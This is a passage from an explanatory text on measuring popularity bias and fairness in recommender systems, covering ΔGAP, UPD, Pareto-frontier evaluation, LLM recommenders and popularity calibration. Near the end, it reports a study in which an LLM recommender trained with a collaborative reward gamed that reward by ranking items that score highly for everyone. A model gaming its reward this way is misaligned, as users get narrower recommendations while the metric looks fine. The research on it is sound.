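A system that picked items at random would do well on most exposure measures. Some researchers therefore compare each item's exposure with its relevance, meaning whether users want it according to the test data. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, tested all such measures for individual items that researchers had published by October 2023. These are five of them:

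- Inequity of Amortized Attention (IAA) is the average gap between an item's exposure to a user and its relevance to that user.
- II-F is the distance between the actual lists and ideal ones that give all of a user's relevant items equal exposure.
- AI-F is the same distance after averaging over users.
- Mean Max Envy (MME) is how much the average item would gain by swapping its exposure with that of the best-placed other item.
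- Item Worse-Off (IWO) is the percentage of wanted items that do at least 10 per cent worse than they would with random lists.

The test used four recommenders on four datasets, with and without a re-ranking step that moved items with little exposure up from places 11–25. Re-ranking made exposure more even but recommendations much less accurate. For the most accurate recommender on Last.fm, it improved the Gini index from 0.872 to 0.728 and cut NDCG from 0.261 to 0.115. The most accurate system almost never had the most even exposure, so a good combined measure would have to balance accuracy and evenness.

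None of the combined measures did this reliably. IAA and II-F ranked the systems much as accuracy did, with τ between 0.57 and 1. The rankings from MME and AI-F were closer to those from the exposure measures, and their correlations with accuracy were zero or negative. IWO's rankings didn't consistently match either group. A researcher could therefore choose a measure that makes an accurate system look better, or one that favors a system that spreads exposure evenly.

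The scores were also hard to interpret. For ItemKNN's recommendations on a set of ten million MovieLens ratings, IWO was 0.969, which means about 97 per cent of the wanted films did worse than they would have with random lists. AI-F was 0.000 for the same recommendations, which looks perfectly fair.

In a repeat of the synthetic test, IAA, MME, II-F and AI-F stayed between 0 and 0.0015 while accuracy and evenness rose from almost nothing to their maximum. These four measures are insensitive because most users want very few of the items. Even when a list holds ten unwanted items and misses all ten that the user wants, only 20 of the 10,000 items count against the system.

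The thesis describes a follow-up that rescaled four of the combined measures, including IAA and II-F, so that they run from 0 to 1 when each user gets one list and relevance is a yes-or-no judgement. The rescaling spreads out the scores, but IAA and II-F still tend to agree with accuracy.

In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) measure how far a system is from the best trade-off between fairness and relevance that the test data allow, instead of combining exposure and relevance item by item.

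In the toy example, given the five users' later choices in the previous section, the most accurate lists would be AB, AE, AE, BF and HC. Nine of their ten slots hold wanted items, and the Gini index is 0.54. Replacing some of the wanted items with neglected ones makes exposure more even. When every item appears once, the Gini index is 0 and at most five slots hold a wanted item. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither accuracy nor evenness can improve without the other getting worse.

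The researcher then picks a point on the frontier, such as the midpoint if accuracy and fairness matter equally, and measures each system's distance from it. The actual toy lists contain six wanted items and have a Gini index of 0.66, so they are both less accurate and less fair than the most accurate lists.

This method can favour a different system than a simple average of the two scores would. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three made-up systems. System A has the best average, 0.55, because it is very fair, while system C averages 0.5. But C is closer to the midpoint of the frontier, 0.376 away compared with 0.582 for A.

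They then tested the method with four recommenders and three re-ranking methods on six datasets. No existing measure matched its rankings consistently, and the mismatch was larger on bigger datasets and with accuracy measures that depend on list order, such as NDCG. With such measures, according to the thesis, averaging led to a different conclusion almost half the time.

This disagreement shows that the other measures can't substitute for distance to the frontier. It doesn't show that the distance is a better guide to what users or artists would consider fair. Rampisela and colleagues also ran tests with artificial recommendations and concluded that their method was more robust than the alternatives. Someone must still decide how much fairness should count. The frontier also depends on the test data, which contain few choices of obscure items.

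## Users with mainstream and niche tastes: films and music

Swapping the recommendations of a person who likes hits and a person who likes obscure films would make both people's recommendations worse but leave ARP, catalogue coverage and the Gini index unchanged. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared users' recommendations with the films they had already rated. On MovieLens 1M, people who liked less popular films got the recommendations that least matched their past ratings. Later studies of music and books had partly conflicting results, largely because their recommenders chose from different sets of items.

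### Three groups of film viewers

The film study counted a film as popular if it was among the 20 per cent with the most ratings. For each of the 6,040 users, the researchers calculated what share of the films the user had rated were popular. They then sorted the users by this share and divided them into three groups:

| Group | Position in the ranking | Users (approx.) | Films in their histories |
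|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | Bottom 20% | 1,210 | More than half are less popular films |
| Diverse | Middle 60% | 3,620 | A mixture |
| Blockbuster-focused | Top 20% | 1,210 | More than 85% are popular, on average |

Group average popularity (GAP) is the average popularity of each user's films, averaged over the group. A film's popularity here is the fraction of all users who rated it.

GAP(g) = (1 ÷ number of users in group g) × sum over users in g of [total popularity of the user's films ÷ number of the user's films]

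The researchers calculated GAP once for the films that a group had rated and once for the films that the system recommended to it. The relative change between the two is delta GAP, which is popularity lift for a group instead of a single user:

ΔGAP(g) = [GAP of recommendations − GAP of histories] ÷ GAP of histories

Here is an example with two users in each group:

| Group | Average popularity of each user's past films | GAP of histories | Average popularity of each user's list | GAP of recommendations | ΔGAP |
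|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 4% and 8% | 6% | 20% and 28% | 24% | (24 − 6)/6 = 3 |
| Blockbuster-focused | 22% and 26% | 24% | 29% and 31% | 30% | (30 − 24)/24 = 0.25 |

The niche users' ΔGAP is larger partly because their lists moved further (18 percentage points, compared with 6) and partly because their starting value is smaller. If their lists had moved only 6 points, their ΔGAP would still be 1, four times that of the blockbuster group.

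### Results for films

The film study tested two neighbourhood methods, ItemKNN and UserKNN (which recommends what similar users liked), and two matrix factorisation methods, biased matrix factorisation (BMF) and SVD++ (which also learns from which films a user chose to rate). The researchers tuned all four so that about a tenth of the recommended films appeared in users' held-back ratings. They added two baselines, one recommending the most popular films and the other recommending random films.

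Niche users had the highest ΔGAP with every algorithm. The most-popular baseline had the largest increases, followed by ItemKNN. Random recommendations were less popular than the items in users' histories. SVD++ came closest to preserving each group's share of popular films.

The film study shows its ΔGAP values only in a chart, but a companion paper gives numbers. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation*, gave the measure the name popularity lift and applied it to MovieLens and Yahoo Movies. They sorted users into ten groups by the average popularity of the films they had rated. These are the results for the two groups at the ends of the range:

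| Algorithm | MovieLens, most niche | MovieLens, most mainstream | Yahoo, most niche | Yahoo, most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 15.70 | 0.56 | 15.13 | −0.25 |
| ItemKNN | 12.19 | 0.46 | 11.57 | −0.26 |
| BMF | 10.60 | 0.09 | 3.08 | −0.87 |
| UserKNN | 9.17 | 0.35 | 5.74 | −0.31 |
| SVD++ | 7.06 | −0.09 | 1.96 | −0.84 |

ItemKNN's recommendations to the most niche MovieLens group were about 13 times as popular as the films these users had rated. However, few MovieLens users were in the most niche or most mainstream groups, so the largest numbers apply to a small minority.

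The baseline in the first row recommends the most popular films, which gives everyone nearly the same list, so the difference between 15.70 and 0.56 comes almost entirely from the users' histories. Any system that ignores taste will have a much higher lift for niche users. The personalised algorithms reduced that lift but were far from removing it.

The same paper compared men and women on MovieLens. Women had a higher lift with every algorithm except SVD++, for example 1.76 against 1.58 with ItemKNN. With most algorithms, the genres recommended to women also matched their histories less well. The data contain 4,330 men and 1,708 women, and the researchers suggest that the algorithms may have learned men's habits better.

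### The music study

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) repeated the film study on Last.fm data, with artists as the items. They gave each user a "mainstreaminess" score, which measures how closely a person's listening matches that of all Last.fm users. They then selected three groups of 1,000 from more than 120,000 users: those with the lowest scores, those around the median and those with the highest. These 3,000 users had listened to 352,805 artists.

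All the personalised algorithms except NMF, a form of matrix factorisation that allows no negative numbers, recommended artists who were more popular than those in the users' histories. But the three groups had similar ΔGAP values, and differed clearly only under the most-popular baseline. Kowald and colleagues suspected that the values were similar because the catalogue was much larger.

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, later published the lift for films, anime and music side by side. Each dataset had three groups of 1,000 users:

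| Algorithm | Users' taste for popular items | MovieLens | MyAnimeList | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | Low | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| UserKNN | Medium | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| UserKNN | High | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| NMF | Low | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| NMF | Medium | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| NMF | High | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Niche users had the highest popularity lift for films and anime but the lowest for music. Kowald now attributes the difference to repeat listening. People usually watch a film once but play the same artists many times, and popularity lift counts an artist once whether the user played them once or 500 times. He proposed weighting each artist by the number of plays but had not yet tested this.

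### Which items the recommender could choose from

Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, found a simpler explanation for most of the disagreement. They reran the film and music studies along with a third study, of books, by Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*. The three studies had used different rules for which items could appear on a user's list:

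| Study | Items the system could recommend |
|---|---|
| Films | Everything the user had not rated in the training data |
| Music | Only the artists in the user's own held-back data |
| Books | Every book, including those the user had already rated |

Daniil and colleagues learned the film study's rule by writing to its authors, who had not published their code.

Under the music study's rule, every recommended artist is one the user listened to, so the lists stay close to the user's taste. The effect is extreme for books, because the average reader in the Book-Crossing data had rated 14 books, so about three were held back and a list of ten included them all. When Daniil and colleagues applied this rule to the book data, the ΔGAP for niche readers was between −0.06 and −0.05 with all eleven algorithms.

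The rule for which films a model can recommend can reverse a result. On MovieLens, NMF had a ΔGAP of 0.50 for niche users when it could recommend only their held-back films, but −0.93 when the same trained model could recommend any film the user had not rated in the training data.

Daniil and colleagues consider the film study's rule the most realistic. These are the results under that rule for five of their eleven algorithms, in the order niche / diverse / blockbuster-focused, with users grouped as in the film study:

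| Algorithm | MovieLens | Last.fm | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 2.70 / 1.70 / 1.09 | 5.81 / 3.24 / 2.14 | 11.17 / 5.18 / 2.91 |
| NeuMF | 1.88 / 1.33 / 0.94 | 3.83 / 2.15 / 1.38 | 10.27 / 4.71 / 2.61 |
| HPF (matrix factorisation designed for counts) | 1.04 / 0.83 / 0.60 | 1.20 / 1.00 / 0.87 | 2.71 / 1.43 / 0.82 |
| VAECF (neural network that reconstructs a user's history) | 0.82 / 0.93 / 0.73 | 1.19 / 1.58 / 1.33 | 4.19 / 2.74 / 1.91 |
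| NMF | −0.93 / −0.95 / −0.96 | −0.79 / −0.87 / −0.91 | −0.47 / −0.73 / −0.83 |

Niche users had the highest ΔGAP on all three datasets, including the music data, with BPR, NeuMF and HPF, but only on the book data with VAECF. The film study's finding therefore extends to music with the first three algorithms but not with VAECF.

NMF got negative values because it recommended obscure films that almost nobody wanted, so they are not a sign of fairness. Its NDCG (ranking accuracy from 0 to 1) on MovieLens was at most 0.013 for any group. Naghiaei and colleagues had named NMF, plain matrix factorisation and random recommendations among the fairest algorithms for books. In the rerun, neither NMF nor plain matrix factorisation had an NDCG above 0.007 on books.

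Tuning also affects the results. Daniil and colleagues used default settings, and their UserKNN recommended films that hardly anyone had rated, whereas the tuned UserKNN in the film study strongly favoured popular films. In a follow-up, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) tested different settings on three real and five synthetic datasets and found that the settings could change the conclusion about popularity bias, depending on the data.

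*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) studied recommenders that add noise to protect users' data. It again found the highest lift among niche users, on both MovieLens 1M and Yelp business reviews. With less noise, the models recommended popular items to niche users even more.

### Did niche users get less accurate recommendations?

Kowald and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual scores. The scores were play counts rescaled to a maximum of 1,000. Users with the least mainstream taste had the largest error with all four personalised algorithms. With NMF, the most accurate of these, the error was 38.5 for this group, 30.6 for users with moderately mainstream taste and 37.3 for those with the most mainstream taste. Kowald and colleagues suggest that the middle group did best because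 its members had the longest listening histories, averaging 715 artists compared with about 500 in the other groups.

*Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* extended the comparison to films, books and anime. The low group had the largest error in all 16 combinations of algorithm and dataset, though the differences were sometimes small. With UserKNN on MovieLens, the average error was 0.80 stars for the low group and 0.72 for the high group.

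These errors cover only items that the users chose anyway, so they say little about the quality of a top-ten list. NDCG is more informative here. Under the film study's rule for candidates, Daniil and colleagues found these values for niche / blockbuster-focused users:

| Algorithm | MovieLens | Last.fm | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.477 / 0.444 | 0.236 / 0.479 | 0.007 / 0.070 |
| NeuMF | 0.501 / 0.492 | 0.279 / 0.550 | 0.005 / 0.066 |
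| HPF | 0.600 / 0.566 | 0.389 / 0.544 | 0.006 / 0.067 |
| VAECF | 0.584 / 0.579 | 0.448 / 0.594 | 0.018 / 0.108 |

Niche users got clearly less accurate lists for music and books. For films, their lists were slightly more accurate than those of blockbuster-focused users, even though the recommended films were much more popular than the ones in their histories. One likely reason is that niche users on MovieLens had rated the most films, so more of their ratings were in the test data and a ten-film list was more likely to include a film they had rated.

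Among the algorithms that Naghiaei and colleagues tested on books, the more accurate ones tended to recommend more popular books, as measured by ΔGAP, to bestseller-focused readers (a correlation of 0.79) and diverse readers (0.66). There was no such relationship for niche readers.

### Who counts as a niche user?

Dividing users into groups raises the same problem as dividing items into head and tail, and the film study needs both divisions. Its item cutoff, the top 20 per cent of films, determines each user's share of popular films, and its user cutoff then determines who is niche. Other studies have drawn the line elsewhere:

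| Study | What it sorts users by | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Film study; Naghiaei and colleagues | Share of popular items in the history | 20%, 60% and 20% of users |
| Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) | Share of popular items in the history | Three equal groups |
| Companion paper to the film study | Average popularity of past items | Ten groups of unequal size |
| Kowald and colleagues | Mainstreaminess | 1,000 users each from the bottom, middle and top |
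| Luo and colleagues | Share of popular items in the history | Split at 50% |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Share of popular or niche interactions | Cutoff at 70% |

A rule such as "the bottom 20 per cent" always produces a niche group, even on a platform where everyone has fairly mainstream taste. Luo and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, and Shashidhar and colleagues use 70 per cent. A fixed threshold has a clearer meaning but can produce groups of very different sizes. Comparing extreme groups also makes the contrast look larger. For example, the lifts above 10 in the companion paper come from the most niche of ten groups.

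How researchers group users can change which users seem worst off. When Daniil and colleagues grouped Last.fm users by their share of popular artists, HPF had its highest ΔGAP for niche users (1.20, against 0.87 for blockbuster-focused users). When they grouped the same people by mainstreaminess, ΔGAP was 0.66 for the least mainstream users and 1.22 for the most mainstream.

In the film study, niche users also had the longest rating histories, and blockbuster-focused users had the shortest. The researchers point out that active users eventually run out of popular films. Only about 740 films on MovieLens counted as popular, so someone who had rated 1,000 must have rated at least about 260 less popular ones. Some niche users may therefore be enthusiasts who have already seen the popular films and moved on to others.

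Active users probably don't choose niche items only because they run out of hits. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) studied location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They split users at the median by activity and, separately, by the average popularity of their items. They then shuffled the interactions at random, keeping each user's activity and each item's popularity the same. In all three datasets, the real data contained significantly more users who were both active and niche than the shuffled data did.

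These active niche users made up 23 to 26 per cent of the users but supplied 38 to 45 per cent of the interactions. Liu and colleagues trained LightGCN on a random fifth of the users and then added users from one group at a time. Adding active niche users improved average accuracy for the original fifth the most, although on the business reviews every group helped only a little.

Diverse users had the longest histories in the book data, but the medium group had the longest in the music data. Niche and mainstream users therefore differ in how much training and test data they have as well as in taste, and which group has more data varies by dataset.

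### User Popularity Deviation

Group averages can hide mismatches between users' tastes and their recommendations. Suppose half the films a person has watched are hits, each rated by 30 per cent of users, and the other half are obscure films, each rated by 2 per cent. The average is 16 per cent. A list of ten films each rated by 16 per cent of users gives a ΔGAP of 0, although it contains neither the hits nor the obscure films that the person likes. A group's ΔGAP can also be 0 if one member gets a list that is too popular and another gets one that is too obscure, because the errors cancel out.

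Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2021) proposed User Popularity Deviation (UPD) to measure these mismatches. It uses their division of items into head, middle and tail. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the shares of head, middle and tail items in the user's history (p). Each item counts in proportion to the rating the user gave it, so a film with five stars counts five times as much as a film with one.
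2. Work out the shares of the same groups in the user's recommendations (q).
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If m is the average of p and q for each item group, then

Divergence = ½ × sum over item groups of [p × log₂(p/m)] + ½ × sum over item groups of [q × log₂(q/m)]

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the list and the history have no item group in common. A share of zero in the list or the history adds nothing to that distribution's sum. To calculate UPD, the divergence is averaged within each user group, and those group averages are then averaged.

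As an example, take a user whose history is 30 per cent head, 20 per cent middle and 50 per cent tail, and whose list is 70 per cent head, 30 per cent middle and no tail:

| | Head | Middle | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (p) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Recommendations (q) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Average (m) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| p × log₂(p/m) | −0.221 | −0.064 | 0.500 | 0.215 |
| q × log₂(q/m) | 0.340 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.419 |

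The divergence is half of 0.215 plus half of 0.419, or about 0.32. UPD compares each user's list with that user's own history before averaging, so a list that is too popular for one user cannot cancel out a list that is too obscure for another.

In the 2021 experiments, the researchers compared existing remedies for popularity bias with their own re-ranking method, Calibrated Popularity, which tries to match each user's shares of head, middle and tail items. At one setting on MovieLens, it had the same ARP and precision as Discrepancy Minimization, which tries to recommend a wider range of items. But Calibrated Popularity had a UPD of 0.15, against 0.30 for Discrepancy Minimization, so it did better at matching popular and obscure films to users' tastes. Part of this advantage is built in, because Calibrated Popularity chooses items using the same divergence that UPD is based on.

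On MovieLens, Discrepancy Minimization and the re-ranking method from the first 2019 experiment had almost the same overall UPD (0.302 and 0.308), compared with 0.368 for RankALS without any remedy. When UPD was calculated separately for each user group, the re-ranking method matched the tastes of blockbuster-focused users better, while Discrepancy Minimization matched those of niche users better.

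Calibrated Popularity matched users' tastes more closely and improved catalogue coverage, with some loss of precision. At the setting the researchers chose for their main comparison, it lowered UPD on MovieLens to 0.152 and raised coverage from 19 to 28 per cent, while precision fell from 0.327 to 0.289. On a set of Last.fm albums, it had the best UPD, coverage, Gini index and ARP of all the methods, and precision fell only from 0.076 to 0.071.

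Unlike the sign of ΔGAP, UPD does not show whether a list is too popular or too obscure. It also misses changes within an item group, as Schirmer and colleagues point out. Finally, it ignores content. A documentary and a film noir may be equally obscure, but a person who likes one may dislike the other.

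## Matching each user's taste for popular items: newer recommenders, 2024 to 2026

Popularity lift compares averages, so a single hit can change it a great deal. Suppose a user has rated ten films, each with 100 ratings, and is recommended films that also have 100 ratings each, so the lift is 0. Replacing one of the ten with a blockbuster that has 10,000 ratings raises the history's average to 1,090 and lowers the lift to −0.91, although the other nine films are the same. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) proposed a measure that reacts less to such hits and used it to test whether language models favour popular films more than ordinary recommenders do.

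### The log popularity difference

Lichtenberg and colleagues began with five requirements for a measure of this kind:

- The score settles down as the amount of data grows.
- The score is 0 when the recommendations are as popular as the user's history.
- Swapping the recommendations and the history changes only the sign.
- A given change in an item's popularity matters more for an obscure item than for a hit.
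- Making a recommended item more popular always raises the score.

By their assessment, popularity lift fails the first, third and fourth. They replaced it with the log popularity difference:

Log popularity difference = average of log(popularity) over the recommended items − average of log(popularity) over the items in the user's history

In the toy example, the user who had chosen C and G (10 and 4 past interactions) was recommended B and D (20 and 8). The lift was 1. With natural logarithms, the log popularity difference is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because the recommendations are typically twice as popular as the user's past choices. If the two lists were swapped, the lift would be −0.5 and the log popularity difference −0.69.

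The first requirement matters because some films get far more ratings than others. Lichtenberg and colleagues fitted a curve to the rating counts in a MovieLens dataset and found a distribution that in theory has no finite average. The average in a real catalogue is always finite, since no film can have more ratings than there are users, but a few films dominate it. When the researchers added films to a running average one at a time, the average jumped as soon as they added the most-rated film.

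The two measures still gave strongly correlated scores across the study's 16 sets of results, so the choice between them may rarely change which recommender looks more biased.

### Four language models and a list of films

Language models might favour popular films because the text they learn from discusses those films more often. To test this, Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four models from 2023, all since superseded, the titles of the films a user had watched and asked for ten more. They ran the test on five samples of 1,000 users from MovieLens 10M, a dataset of ten million ratings of 10,000 films. The prompt excluded films the user had already seen and films released after 2008, which the dataset does not contain.

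The ordinary recommenders were UserKNN, ItemKNN, a list of the most popular films, and random choice. The table's third column gives the log popularity difference as a ratio. The hit rate is the share of users whose list contained at least one film from their held-back ratings.

| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Popularity relative to history | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.46 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |
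| ItemKNN | 0.96 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| UserKNN | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| Random | −4.02 | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

Three of the four language models matched the average popularity of users' past films more closely than any ordinary recommender did, and Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that language models usually have less popularity bias. But the study includes only two personalised recommenders, and one of them, UserKNN, did better than GPT-3.5 and almost as well as Claude Instant. A list can also match the average popularity of a user's films without containing anything the user wants to watch, and UserKNN found a wanted film for five times as many users as GPT-4 did. The comparison was uneven, because UserKNN used thousands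 of other people's ratings while the language models were given only one person's list.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. One version asked for films about as popular as those the user had watched. It lowered Claude 2.1's score from 0.38 to 0.18 but GPT-4's only from 0.39 to 0.34, and both models became less accurate. Another version asked for "indie, niche, or less well-known movies". GPT-4's recommendations were then a little over a third as popular as the users' past films, and its hit rate fell from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent. With the same prompt, about a third of GPT-3.5's suggestions fell outside the valid list, for instance because MovieLens did not contain them. Some of these may have been good recommendations, but an offline test cannot count them as hits.

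Luo and colleagues had similar trouble with prompts in 2026. When asked for a diverse list, their models mostly recommended popular films from several genres. Their own prompt, which also explained which users preferred popular or niche films, worked better, as the coverage figures in an earlier section showed. However, the model probably learned little about individual taste. At the 50 per cent threshold, the researchers counted only nine niche users among the 138,493 in MovieLens 20M. Almost everyone therefore had the same label, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the prompt.

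### Do untrained language models really favour hits less?

Later tests of language models without special training mostly support the 2024 result, with some large caveats. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven language models with six ordinary recommenders on films, music and two kinds of Amazon product. The language models recommended more long-tail items, as measured by APLT. But in the main task, each model could pick only from one item the user had really chosen and a set of items drawn at random, not from the whole catalogue. Since the long tail was the bottom 80 per cent of items, a model choosing at random would get an APLT of about 0.8, so a language model that does not know which items are popular would look unbiased.

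*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often less popular items appeared among large language models' wrong and right predictions, and concluded that popularity bias was still present.

Di Palma and colleagues looked separately at users with no more than ten recorded choices, for whom a model has little data. ChatGPT-4 recommended less popular items than the best conventional recommender on Last.fm (an ARP of 70 against 108), but more popular ones on MovieLens (103 against 65). The MovieLens result is weak evidence because it seems to come from only 13 users. Recommending ten random films to each user covered only 129 different films, and every precision score (the share of recommended films that users wanted) is a multiple of 1/130, as expected from 13 lists of ten.

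Another caveat is that a language model may have been trained on the test data. According to *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), earlier work found that Llama and OpenAI models had memorised MovieLens 1M, and that the models that had memorised more also recommended better. Di Palma and colleagues cite memorisation rates of 81 per cent for GPT-4 and 13 per cent for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

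*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found almost no memorization. It gave three open models all but the last of a user's MovieLens choices and asked for the missing one, which they named in 0.03 to 0.22 per cent of cases. It tested different models and perhaps a different kind of memory, since a model can know which films are in a dataset without knowing who rated them. The hit rates of 5 to 8 per cent in the 2024 study also suggest that its models did not remember the users' ratings.

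### Training on clicks brings the hits back

A company that builds a recommender on a language model would normally fine-tune it, meaning train it further on its own users' choices. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models without fine-tuning as often less biased toward popular items than traditional recommenders, but notes that language models can also amplify this bias. *LBR* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning may have strengthened the preference for popular items.

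Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, found that the most popular 20 per cent of items filled more than 97 per cent of the recommendation slots in three fine-tuned systems. One of them, LC-Rec, had a hit rate up to 45 times as high when the wanted item was popular as when it was not. Increasing the size of its language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not close the gap.

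Yin and colleagues trace the problem to how these systems name items. Each item has a "semantic ID", a short series of codes in which similar items share their first codes, and the model generates an ID one code at a time, much as it generates words. Training raises a code's probability when that code is correct and lowers it otherwise. Codes that belong mainly to unpopular items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probability.

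The disadvantage then multiplies with each code in the ID. If popular codes get 1.5 times the probability they deserve at each of three steps, the popular item ends up with 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the probability it deserves. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) also measured amplification at every step and found it stronger for the later, more specific codes.

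Yin and colleagues' remedy, Ghost, gives each unpopular item the full ID of the most similar popular item plus some extra codes, so that the two compete at only one step. It also penalises the model for writing a popular item's codes when the right answer was an unpopular item. Ghost substantially reduced the bias but made recommendations slightly less accurate.

Models that recommend items by writing out their titles have a related problem. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a version of Llama 3 on about 20 million reading sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service. He gave the model 193,815 headlines and asked it for the article a reader would open next. It produced 20,689 different titles, compared with 101,026 among the articles that readers had most often opened after each headline. It gave one garbled version of a popular headline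 25,840 times, for 13 per cent of the prompts.

This barely showed in the Gini index, which was 0.907 for the model and 0.900 for the readers. That is probably because the calculation left out titles that never appeared, the problem noted earlier with the toy catalogue.

Ishihara's explanation is that the model sees the same string of text thousands of times for a popular article, until it repeats the string in unrelated contexts. The model reproduced titles more exactly when they were more frequent in the data, though the correlations were moderate (0.30 to 0.33). He also trained a model on sessions in which no target title occurred twice. That model produced almost twice as many different titles, but it predicted only 81 articles correctly, down from 2,461. It also had a hundredth of the training data, so the changes could be due to less repetition, less data or both.

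Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good recommendations, is a third way recommendations become concentrated on fewer items. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary recommender's scores as the reward. On Amazon beauty products, this cut the number of different items ranked first across 15,750 users from 1,317 to 837, while the hit rate fell only from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent. On sports products, the number of different items ranked first fell from 840 to 169.

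The recommender that supplied the scores put 3,407 different items in first place across its own lists for the beauty shoppers, so it was not the only cause of the narrow recommendations. Li and colleagues split each score into the item's average over all users and the user's deviation from it. Training on the averages alone left only 32 different items in first place. Subtracting the averages before training raised the number to 1,830, with a slightly lower hit rate of 8.13 per cent. A model rewarded with raw scores can evidently do quite well by learning which items score highly for everyone.

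These results for trained models all concern how concentrated the recommendations are, not whether users were shown more popular items than they prefer. Someone who reads only the most popular headlines would lose little from concentrated recommendations.

### Five requirements for comparing a list with a history

Schirmer and colleagues, a group that includes Schwöbel, took up that comparison in 2026 and set stricter requirements than the 2024 study. They wanted a measure that shows:

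1. **Direction:** whether the recommendations are more or less popular than the history.
2. **Size:** how large the difference is, including small differences.
3. **Spread:** whether the recommendations cover as wide a range of popularity as the history.

They also wanted it to be independent of scale, so that a platform with more users or interactions does not get a different score for that reason alone, and robust to outliers, so that one very popular item cannot decide the result. This is how they rate the existing measures and their own two, which the next part explains:

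| Measure | Direction | Size | Spread | Scale | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity lift | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Log popularity difference | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| User Popularity Deviation (UPD) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration curve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popularity Calibration Error (PCE) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Popularity lift and the log popularity difference do not capture how much popularity varies within a list, because both reduce the list to one average. UPD does not capture the direction of a mismatch or any change within its three item groups.

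If every item's popularity count doubles, both averages in the log popularity difference rise by the logarithm of 2 and the difference stays the same. Schirmer and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they argue that the measure depends on scale because counts grow as interactions accumulate. It changes only when some items grow faster than others, which also changes popularity lift. The logarithm also reduces the effect of outliers. In the example at the start of this section, the blockbuster with 10,000 ratings lowers the lift from 0 to −0.91, as if the recommendations were a tenth as popular as the history. The log popularity difference falls to −0.46, or about two thirds as popular.

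### Popularity quantile calibration, step by step

Schirmer and colleagues compare the full distribution of item popularity in a user's recommendation list with the distribution in the user's history. If the two match, the same share of items falls below any given popularity threshold in both. The method takes its thresholds from the recommendations and checks them against the history.

An invented user likes both obscure and very popular films. The ten films in this user's history have 5, 10, 20, 40, 85, 240, 300, 400, 450 and 550 ratings. The system recommends five films, which have 100, 150, 200, 250 and 350 ratings.

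1. Choose some shares, called quantile levels and written τ. Here they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
2. For each level, find the popularity that this share of the recommendations does not exceed. One film in five has 100 ratings or fewer, so the threshold for 0.2 is 100. The threshold for 0.4 is 150, and so on.
3. Work out what share of the history lies at or below each threshold. This share is written τ̂. Five of the ten films in the history have 100 ratings or fewer, so τ̂ is 0.5 at the first level.
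4. Compare τ̂ with τ. In a perfect match they are equal at every level.

| Level τ | Threshold from the recommendations | Share of history at or below it, τ̂ | (τ − τ̂)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 350 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

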